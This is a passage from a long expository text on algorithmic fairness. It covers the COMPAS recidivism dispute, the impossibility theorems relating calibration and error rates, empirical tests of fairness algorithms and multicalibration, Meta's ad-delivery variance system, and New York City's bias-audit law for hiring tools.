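The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool fails to flag, or 100% minus the true positive rate. ProPublica's complaint was about both false positives and false negatives. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to go unflagged. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, also reported that the tool's predictions of reoffending were right about equally often in both groups, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants.

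Northpointe based its defence on that similarity. The company saw no bias because a flag meant nearly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp defended COMPAS on the related ground that it was calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that both sides' figures were correct. Large gaps in the error rates remained at a cutoff of 7 instead of ProPublica's 4, which some critics had called too low. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge.

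*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in the screening dates that ProPublica allowed into its two-year data. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore probably too high, but the false positive and false negative rates barely changed, so the mistake does not undermine ProPublica's complaint.

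### The theorem for risk scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) asked whether a better tool could have satisfied both ProPublica and the defenders of COMPAS. They took calibration within groups from the defenders and turned ProPublica's complaint into two more conditions. Balance for the positive class requires people who have the outcome to receive the same average score in every group. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't have it. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

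The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a group has N members, of whom μ have the outcome. If the score is calibrated and 100 members score 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to μ. Let y be the average score of members who have the outcome and x the average score of those who don't. Then

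μy + (N − μ)x = μ, and so x = [μ/(N − μ)] (1 − y).

The fraction in square brackets is the group's base rate expressed as odds. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the odds differ, x has to equal two different multiples of 1 − y, which can happen only when 1 − y is zero. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0.

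For example, base rates of 50% and 30% give odds of 1 and 3/7. If people who reoffend have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, then people who don't must average 0.3 in the first group and about 0.13 in the second.

When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions without being useful. For example, it can give every defendant the base rate as a score, which doesn't help a court distinguish between defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if people with identical records must receive identical scores, deciding whether a more informative fair score exists is NP-complete, so theorists expect no fast general method.

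Real tools never meet such conditions exactly, and a vendor might dismiss the theorem as a curiosity about exact equality. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version. If a score meets each condition to within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or people with the outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

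Since f(ε) goes to zero with ε, a score that comes very close to meeting all three conditions requires either nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. But f(ε) shrinks slowly because of the square root. For an error of 1%, it is about 0.105. The base rates in ProPublica's data differ by 12 points, so a tool that met every condition to within 1% would have to give reoffenders an average score of about 0.9. For an error of 5%, f(ε) is about 0.32. The 12-point gap is well below that limit, so the theorem does not rule out a tool that meets all three conditions to within 5%.

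### The identity for yes-or-no flags

The public dispute was mostly about flags, and Chouldechova derived a formula that applies to them directly. Let p be a group's base rate, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for its false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value. Of N people, pN have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome gives

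FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates are in proportion to their odds. Take two groups of 1,000 in which the predictive value and the true positive rate are both 60%:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
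| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each group and its flags are equally reliable, but someone in group 1 who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, Northpointe's researchers had already noticed that error rates are hard to equalize in practice when base rates differ. Sam Corbett-Davies and his colleagues proved much the same result at about the same time, and the psychologist Richard Darlington had proved a similar one for test scores in 1971.

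The identity shows that some gap is unavoidable, but the size of the gap depends on how well the tool predicts, so a vendor can't use the theorem to excuse whatever gap its product has. If the predictive value and the true positive rate in the example were both 90%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%, and the gap would fall from 23 points to 6.

If Black defendants in Broward County had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white defendants, the formula would give them a false positive rate of about 38%. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for about two thirds of the gap that ProPublica found. The rest arises mainly because the same cutoff classified 72% of Black reoffenders as high risk but only 52% of white ones.

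### What a court could give up

A court that wanted to lower the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to accept a difference between Black and white defendants on another measure. Chouldechova calculated that if the predictive values stayed equal, lowering that rate to the white rate would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%.

The court could instead equalize both error rates and let the predictive values differ, for instance by setting a separate cutoff for each group. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants, about 70% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to take a flag more seriously when the defendant was Black, which is why Kleinberg and colleagues think calibration matters.

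Chouldechova still thought that giving up equal predictive values might be the best choice in some cases, because of what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose a court jails every flagged defendant for a year and releases everyone else. Because the false positive rates differ by 21 points, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend about two and a half months longer in jail on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. When a flag brings help instead of jail, a person may have more reason to object to being overlooked. This could happen with PCRA, a score that federal probation officers use partly to decide who needs support.

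Error rates also have a weakness, which Tolan (2018) describes in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, drawing on work by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. The police can lower a group's false positive rate by arresting more innocent people whom the tool will score as low risk. If they arrest 500 more such people from group 1, the group's rate falls from 40% (200 of 500) to 20% (200 of 1,000). The 200 people wrongly flagged are no better off, and 500 more innocent people have been arrested. A low false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that the police and courts treat a group well.

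### How much a small tolerance helps

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Bynum and colleagues argued that the theorems matter less in practice because practitioners usually accept rates that are close. They rounded all rates to whole percentages and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. Across every pair of base rates they tried, the number of combinations rose from 3,640 under exact equality to 199,314 when each rate could differ by up to 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found workable combinations for base rates up to 10 points apart, and in some cases 20.

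The Broward County figures show what such a compromise might involve. Suppose the results for white defendants stay the same, but the tool wrongly flags 28.4% of Black defendants who don't reoffend and misses 52.6% of those who do. The identity permits these rates, and the false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values would each differ by at most five points between the two groups. This disparity is much smaller than the one ProPublica reported, but a court might not want a tool that misses over half of Black reoffenders, nearly twice as many as before.

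Bell and colleagues then looked for near-fair selections in real data on school exams, loans, diabetes, employment and other outcomes. They studied 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, such as loan default and sex, and tried flagging different shares of the population. In all but three combinations, they found at least one share that allowed a near-fair selection.

The size of the gap in base rates did not fully predict where near-fairness would be impossible. In one Ukrainian exam, the outcome was rare among both women (4.3%) and men (10.7%), and no selection achieved near-fairness. In American data on travel times, the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 20.6 points, but all were fairly close to 50%, and near-fairness was possible when flagging between 5% and 55% of people. Dividing people by both race and sex tends to widen the gaps in base rates and makes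 near-fairness harder to achieve.

These results are weaker than they look because the software that chose whom to flag already had access to the outcomes. It searched for a list with roughly equal rates and a limited predictive value. The existence of such a list doesn't mean that a model could produce it from the information available before the outcome. Bell and colleagues acknowledged that finding such a model was an open problem, although they knew of one algorithm that attempted it.

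A five-point tolerance also allows large relative differences when flags are rare. False positive rates of 1% and 5% pass the test, even though innocent people in one group are five times as likely to be flagged. Being close on every measure doesn't make a tool useful, either. Giving everyone in Broward County a score of 0.45 would satisfy both balance conditions exactly and be only six points off each group's base rate. However, Bell and colleagues found many feasible combinations with predictive values above the base rate, so nearly fair tools can be more informative than that.

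Their findings fit the approximate theorem, which allows base rates to differ by 32 points at an error of 5%. The theorems do prove that an imperfect tool cannot equalize all the rates exactly when base rates differ. Whether a particular institution can get close enough depends on its data, how accurately it can predict, and how large a difference it is willing to defend.

### Human judges and multicalibrated scores

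The proof applies whether a judge or a computer estimates each defendant's risk. Kleinberg and colleagues gave a medical example in which more women than men carry a disease. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must be miscalibrated for at least one sex, give higher average scores to healthy people of one sex than the other, or give higher average scores to carriers of one sex than the other. Abolishing COMPAS would therefore not have removed the conflict from Broward County's courts, but it might have made the conflict harder to see, because judges rarely write down probabilities.

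Multicalibration doesn't avoid the conflict either, because a score that is calibrated on thousands of subgroups is calibrated on any two of them, and the theorem applies if those two have different base rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would reply that the resulting imbalance is not unfair, as with the sunny days in their rainy city. That is a moral argument for preferring calibration to balance, and it doesn't follow from the theorem. Hardt and colleagues could satisfy equalized odds only because they did not also require calibration.

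### Beliefs behind the numbers

Kleinberg and colleagues said they were not recommending any definition. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, tried to explain why reasonable people choose different definitions. They separated the qualities a decision-maker cares about, which nobody can observe directly, from the data used to measure them. For example, a college may care about ability but have only test scores.

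People who believe that "what you see is what you get" think the data measure the relevant qualities accurately, so a rule that treats similar test scores similarly also treats similar applicants similarly. People who believe that "we're all equal" think the groups have nearly the same distribution of ability and that differences in scores come from biased measurement. They therefore think a fair rule gives every group a similar distribution of decisions. Others accept that the groups differ but think applicants shouldn't suffer for the schools they grew up near, which leads to the same mathematics.

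Each rule does badly if the other's assumption is true. If a test understates one group's ability, treating equal scores equally carries the understatement into admissions decisions. If the test is accurate and the groups differ in ability, equalizing admission rates turns away stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones. Friedler and colleagues proved guarantees for each rule under its own assumption. A college can't determine from data alone which assumption holds, because it can't observe ability.

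Their theorems compare individual treatment with group outcomes, so they don't directly explain the clash between calibration and error rates. But the same kind of belief matters to that clash, because the incompatibility theorems use recorded base rates. Chouldechova pointed out that American police solved only 46% of reported violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people in the data may have reoffended without getting caught.

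Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 500 in the first group and 300 in the second. The recorded base rates are 50% and 30%, so the theorem applies to any score that predicts the records. The true base rates are equal, so the theorem does not rule out a score that meets all three conditions for actual reoffending, but nobody could verify that a score did. A score calibrated to the records would rate the first group as riskier, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Someone who thinks this describes Broward County has good reason to reject calibration as a test of fairness, while someone who trusts the records may see calibration as the minimum a tool should offer.

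### What the public argument gained

The theorems settled a narrow but important part of the COMPAS dispute. ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's figures were compatible, and better engineering could not have let Northpointe fully satisfy both standards unless the tool predicted perfectly. After 2016, it was no longer reasonable to treat equal predictive values as a refutation of ProPublica's complaint, or unequal error rates on their own as proof that the tool was badly built.

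People could still disagree about whether false positives mattered more than calibration, whether a gap of 21 points was acceptable, and whether courts should jail anyone because of a prediction. Chouldechova called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The scholar Ben Green later went further and argued that the impossibility comes from how the problem is posed. An impossibility theorem about alignment would have the same limitation, since it could show that two demands conflict but not which one to drop.

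The theorem may also have made people give up too early on pursuing several measures of fairness at once. Bell and colleagues say it led researchers and practitioners to design audits and corrections around a single measure. The mathematics doesn't justify that habit, because a court that can't equalize every rate can still measure all of them and try to reduce the worst gaps.

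## Experiments: how fairness algorithms and their users behaved under test

In 2016, Hardt and colleagues published a post-processing method that equalizes error rates by adjusting a trained model's decisions separately for each group. Other researchers then claimed in hundreds of papers to have improved on it. Most rival methods alter the data before training or build the fairness condition into the training itself. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested five of these methods and found no case where any of them worked better than post-processing, though many researchers had assumed they would.

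### Rival methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt argue that two problems had confounded earlier comparisons of fairness methods. Suppose post-processing makes two groups' error rates exactly equal and gets 76% of decisions right, while a new method gets 78% right but leaves a five-point gap between the error rates. The new method might be better, but its advantage might also come from the gap, since approximate equality reduces accuracy less than exact equality does, or from a more accurate underlying model.

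They wrote a linear program that post-processes a model to any gap the user chooses, so that methods can be compared at the same gap. They also introduced "unprocessing" to separate the effect of a fairness method from that of the underlying model. Unprocessing takes a model trained to be fair and resets each group's threshold to get the most accurate decisions, regardless of the gap. This shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness condition, and the same scores can then be post-processed. Suppose the new method reaches 81% accuracy after unprocessing, and post-processing to a five-point gap lowers that to 79%. The new method was then one point less accurate than post-processing could have been with the same scores.

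Cruz and Hardt used five prediction tasks from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each, and one from a medical survey of about 49,000 people. They ran each census task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest, which made 11 tests. For each test they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 methods. The methods were four standard kinds of model, alone or combined with one of the five fairness methods. They measured the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

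The researchers then took the most accurate model after unprocessing and post-processed it to produce gaps of every size. In all 11 tests, its accuracy matched or beat that of every other model with the same gap, within the margin of error. The 2013 method that won ICML's test-of-time award could produce very fair models, but they were much less accurate.

Hardt had an interest in this outcome, since he co-wrote the 2016 method. He also co-wrote *Retiring Adult*, the 2021 paper that introduced the census tasks. But one of the five losing methods was Cruz's own, and the code is public.

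Hardt and colleagues had given a theoretical reason to expect this result in 2016, when they proved that post-processing a nearly optimal score is nearly optimal. Cruz and Hardt think researchers may have overlooked this fact. But the theorem can't be used to determine whether a particular score is close enough to optimal, and other theorists had constructed cases where post-processing does worse than competing methods. An experiment was needed to show that such cases did not turn up in these data.

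A researcher who wanted equal error rates on census-like data could therefore have skipped most of seven years of work, trained the best available model and adjusted its thresholds. But Cruz and Hardt tested only five methods out of a very large number, partly because few of the others have usable public code, and they tested no images or text. Models trained with a fairness method also produced the most accurate scores on three of the five census tasks with four groups, possibly because some of these methods use far more computing time. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) found that methods that build fairness into training could reach higher accuracy than post-processing, although they usually couldn't make the gaps between groups as small.

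The habits of machine learning research probably explain more of the wasted effort than anything peculiar to fairness, including its formalization, which gives researchers a numerical score to compete on. Cruz and Hardt cite similar reviews of information retrieval, recommender systems and image generation, where new methods also failed to beat simple ones in proper comparisons.

### How much accuracy fairness costs

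A fairness condition can lower the best accuracy a model could achieve, but can't raise it. The mathematics doesn't settle whether the loss is large enough to matter to an institution. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured the loss in programs that had to choose a limited number of people or places to help.

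Three of their four cases came from projects with governments. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose, California, had to decide which of 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties to inspect first for safety violations. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach the 10,000 students in the state of San Salvador who were most likely to drop out. For the fourth case, they used public data from a crowdfunding site for teachers and imagined a program that could help 1,000 struggling projects.

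Rodolfa and colleagues asked whether people who needed help were equally likely to be on the list whatever their group, which means equal true positive rates. With the unadjusted models, the rate in Johnson County was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity between students of normal age for their grade and older students reached 250%. The researchers equalized the rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds using data from one period and tested them on a later one, as a real program would have to.

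The adjustments greatly reduced the disparities, while the share of correct choices on the list changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases. One point equals five people on Johnson County's list and 100 students on El Salvador's. None of these changes was statistically significant, but some of the tests covered only a few periods and could have missed a small loss.

The loss of accuracy was probably small because each program could help only a few people, so those just above and just below the threshold all had fairly high risk. If 55% of the people near the threshold in each group will return to jail, replacing 40 white people on the county's list with 40 Black people loses 22 correct choices and gains 22. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses when a program reaches further down the list or when its data predict outcomes much less accurately for one group.

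They also tried a more complicated approach that picks the best model for each group separately. It worked less well for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up only about 11% of the data, apparently because the choice of model overfitted to such a small group. When the researchers resampled the data to raise that share above 20%, the approach became competitive.

These findings support equal opportunity in programs that hand out scarce help. They provide much less evidence about a court that wants to equalize false positive rates, because Rodolfa and colleagues did not test that.

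### Whether multicalibration improves ordinary models

Multicalibration algorithms correct a trained model until its scores are calibrated in many overlapping subgroups. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) checked how often ordinary models need this correction. They ran two families of multicalibration algorithm more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets about people, and another 1,700 times on images and text. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 groups and recorded the largest calibration error in any group.

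The table compares some of the untreated models with the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and with isotonic regression, an older method that recalibrates everyone's scores together, regardless of group.

| Data and model | Untreated | Hébert-Johnson algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, simple neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Medical survey, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
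| Online comments, DistilBERT language model | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 neural network | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, the correction did not significantly improve simple neural networks, except on a set of mortgage applications that was harder to predict. It greatly improved crude models such as naive Bayes, but isotonic regression often did nearly as well. Results were better on images and text, where the Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments. The error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in the best case, a model that reads medical images.

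Good models may need little correction because ordinary training already makes much of the same correction. If a model's scores for some easily described group are consistently too low, raising them reduces the training error, so training a flexible model will tend to raise them. Theorists have proved versions of this for idealized training. Correction also uses data the model could otherwise have learned from. For neural networks on the mortgage data, holding back 40% of the training data for correction gave the worst-served group its best calibration but lowered accuracy by about two points.

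Hansen and colleagues tested predefined groups, but much of multicalibration's appeal is that it protects groups nobody thought to list. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested that case in *MCGrad* (2025). Their algorithm trains a series of decision trees on each person's features and the model's current score, so it can find where the scores are wrong without a list of groups. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving on held-out data.

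One experiment used MCGrad and the Hébert-Johnson algorithm to correct logistic regression models on 11 datasets, and measured the worst calibration error over a large, automatically generated collection of groups. MCGrad reduced this error by 56.1% on average. The Hébert-Johnson algorithm reduced it by 1.4% on average and increased it on four datasets. On only the groups that Hansen and colleagues had listed, the average reductions were 54% for MCGrad and 36% for Hébert-Johnson. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also found that correction usually reduced the error, except on one dataset where the uncorrected model was already well calibrated.

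These results look more favourable than the 2024 ones, partly because Tax and colleagues measured error in standard deviations, which makes the same error count for more in a larger group. If a group's scores are near 50% and average half a percentage point too low, the measure is about 1 for a group of 10,000 people and about 10 for a group of a million. Some of their datasets have over three million rows, while the largest in the 2024 study had about 200,000. A 56% reduction may therefore mean removing errors that are statistically certain but too small for any borrower to notice.

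Meta also compared MCGrad with a standard calibration method on 27 models already serving its users, and MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. The comparison measured how well the models predicted, not how they treated any group. Tax and colleagues present the result as evidence of "business value", so Meta seems to have adopted a definition that theorists wrote to prevent discrimination mainly because it improved predictions.

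### The data behind the tests

Researchers have tested fairness algorithms on a few datasets. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) identifies Adult, COMPAS and South German Credit as the field's de facto benchmark, and uses all three for that reason, despite their known problems. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) lists dozens of papers that used Adult alone.

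Adult comes from 1994 census data on 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. No bank or employer makes that decision, so equal error rates on Adult don't show that anyone received a fair loan or a fair interview. *Retiring Adult* (2021) proposed the newer and much larger census tasks to replace it, but one of them is still to predict who has a high income. The new tasks can also be too easy to teach researchers much about fairness methods. Cruz and Hardt found that when the data included only Black and white people, the most accurate model on two of the five tasks had a gap below one point before anyone tried to make it fair.

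Cruz and Hardt left out the original German credit data because they have only 1,000 rows, from 1973 to 1975, and coding problems make it impossible to recover each person's sex reliably. They also left out COMPAS because of biased measurement and because information about the outcome had leaked into the data used to predict it.

The COMPAS data record rearrests instead of crimes, so uneven policing can distort any test that uses them. No benchmark result on arrest data can therefore show how an algorithm changed errors in predicting crime. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) studied this problem by adding simulated undetected crimes to observed arrests, since the real number of undetected crimes is unknown.

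Most researchers also reduce the outcome to whether a person was rearrested within two years. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) examined how long people went before rearrest, using statistical methods that account for people who drop out of observation. It found racial disparities among defendants with the same COMPAS score, on a scale of 1 to 10. The disparities remained after deliberate changes to the scores that should have made them harder to detect. This weakens the claim that a COMPAS score means the same thing whatever the defendant's race, though heavier policing could produce the same pattern.

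### People who see the scores

A score that satisfies equalized odds can still lead to unfair decisions, because equalized odds covers only the score's error rates, and people decide how to use the score. Suppose a score wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every flag in one group but overrides a quarter of the wrong flags in the other, the final false positive rates are 20% and 15%.

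For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested before it. Some participants saw a risk score as well as a description of the defendant, and payments rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs. Green and Chen later extended the work to loan decisions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of an invited talk by Chen, reports that participants who saw the scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk. Better calibration would not obviously prevent either effect.

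*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) repeated one of Green and Chen's conditions, in which participants made a prediction, saw the score and could then revise their answer. It again found that the score influenced predictions differently depending on the defendant's race. But it did not reproduce their finding that participants on average rated Black defendants as riskier than the score suggested and white defendants as less risky.

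In the 2022 experiment, the algorithm's predictions had a larger racial disparity than those of any group of participants, even though the participants could see each defendant's race and the algorithm could not. When a second model decided whether to offer participants advice, the racial gaps in their false positive and false negative rates were both significantly smaller than the algorithm's. People can therefore reduce a disparity in a score as well as add to it, and a court can't predict which will happen from a theorem about the score.

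It is much less clear whether judges behave like these participants. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* argues that a few sentences about a case are a poor substitute for a hearing, and that the wording of the task can affect the answers. Predicting an arrest also differs from deciding to jail someone, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) set out to measure that difference. A judge may think a defendant is likely to be rearrested and still release him because the charge is minor.

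## What happened when fairness metrics reached companies, courts and regulators

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote a textbook on fairness with Barocas and Hardt and then left the field, partly out of disillusionment. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, an essay for a 2026 book, Narayanan (2025) judged the fairness movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He includes civil rights groups and journalists in the movement as well as academics, so his verdict covers much more than theory.

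Narayanan traces many of the remaining harms to institutions that already worked badly, which correcting an algorithm does not fix. He traces others to missing procedural protections. In the 2010s, Dutch officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Such systems often rely on flawed data and give the accused no way to appeal, and equalizing error rates across groups would not provide one.

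The third cause is political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon chose which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in an eligible area. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. People who accept these facts can still disagree about whether a retailer should make up for residential segregation. Narayanan thinks the public should settle such questions, because people can find a definition of fairness to justify almost any answer.

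He concedes that the movement had some successes. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased against women, British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor areas, and Meta built a system that changes who sees certain ads. He may be underestimating the movement's effect, because he argues from examples rather than a count, and a vendor that quietly fixes a biased tool before selling it causes no scandal for him to cite. Meta's system is the best documented of the successes he lists, because outsiders have tested it.

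### Meta's advertising system

In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over allegations of discriminatory advertising. Meta (2023) said that it had already stopped advertisers from targeting some ads by gender, age or zip code, but that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an ad. Dwork's group had rejected deleting sensitive fields for the same reason, in a paper that began with worries about advertisers steering people.

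Under the settlement, Meta compares each group's share of an ad's showings with that group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience saw on Meta in the past 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each received half of the general showings, but the ad went to men 40% of the time and to women 60%, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 showings, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less by gender in 91.7% of ads and by race in 81%. Meta guesses users' race from their surnames and zip codes.

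Meta meets these targets by adjusting bids. Each time it can show a user an ad, it holds an auction and ranks the ads by

bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

If an ad has reached too few men, the Variance Reduction System predicts whether raising or lowering its bid for each user will reduce the variance, and changes the bid accordingly. It predicts this from a summary of the user's data that does not state the user's race or gender.

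*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system by buying ads. The study ran two copies of each of six ads, including one for a hair product and one for golf, and declared one copy a housing ad to switch the system on. It measured race and gender separately, on three audiences each, which gave 36 pairs. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender had less room to improve, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases.

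Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's target percentages, so they estimated them from the ads that ran with the system on. This method favours the system somewhat. But with the system on, ads for hair products and golf reached similar racial audiences, which would be unlikely if the system did nothing.

With Meta's system on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six paired runs of the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw it less. The settlement allows this because its terms cover only percentages, just as the 2011 definition of individual fairness let a lender treat Ann worse without treating Ben any better. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits an ad's budget. It reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so the loss came from Meta's design and was avoidable.

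The settlement also has Meta count showings instead of people. An ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by gender. Each ad counts equally towards the targets, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet its target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not claim that it does.

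Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, with weaker results. Black users received about 43% of the hair-product ad's showings when Imana and colleagues declared it a housing ad, and 55–60% when they declared it a job or credit ad. Without the system, the share was 60–65%. They tested only one ad this way, but the result suggests that Meta does less where the settlement does not bind it.

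Upturn (2025) objects that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics such as race and gender. Kearns and colleagues had published a way to check combinations five years before the settlement. Verification is also weak, because Meta pays the outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, and supplies the totals that Guidehouse uses to recalculate the variance. *Don't count on Meta's new AI system to solve discriminatory ads* reports that gaps in Guidehouse's first compliance report made its favourable conclusion hard to check. The system appears to have reduced racial disparities in who sees housing ads, but nobody has measured whether more people found homes as a result.

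### New York's bias audits

New York City went further than Meta's settlement by requiring many companies to publish fairness metrics. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race, each sex and each combination of the two by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

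Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination since 1978. New York's law relies on publicity, rather than a required ratio, to push employers towards fairer tools.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance (2024)*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which employers are exempt. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey,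 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for over a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports included about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, often with some automation. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios were all for races or combinations of race and sex, so comparing only men and women would have missed them all.

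The students' audit reports had looked much better, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Part of the difference comes from counting ratios rather than audits. An audit can report 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial groups and their 14 combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 42% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Selective publication probably matters too. Auditors told researchers that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients paid for an audit and then kept it private. A client has good reason to keep a bad result private, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

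The published ratios are also unreliable. In 83% of audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. That is an extreme assumption, but even when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%. For tools that give scores, auditors report how many people in each group scored above the median. This is of little use to an employer that interviews only the top 5%, since two groups can have the same share of people above the median while one of them takes nearly all the top places.

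The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement of the law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the recommended changes, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

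### Audits of tools that may not work

A tool that scores applicants at random would pass a bias audit, because with enough applicants it would select every group at nearly the same rate. New York allowed auditors to use test data when real data were scarce, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditors had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

Narayanan thinks many hiring tools are little better than random. Some judge personality from a recorded video interview, or from how long a candidate waits before popping a balloon on a screen. Journalists who tested one video tool got much higher scores for the same recording after digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether its tools predict job performance. Vendors have nevertheless advertised their bias audits to reassure employers.

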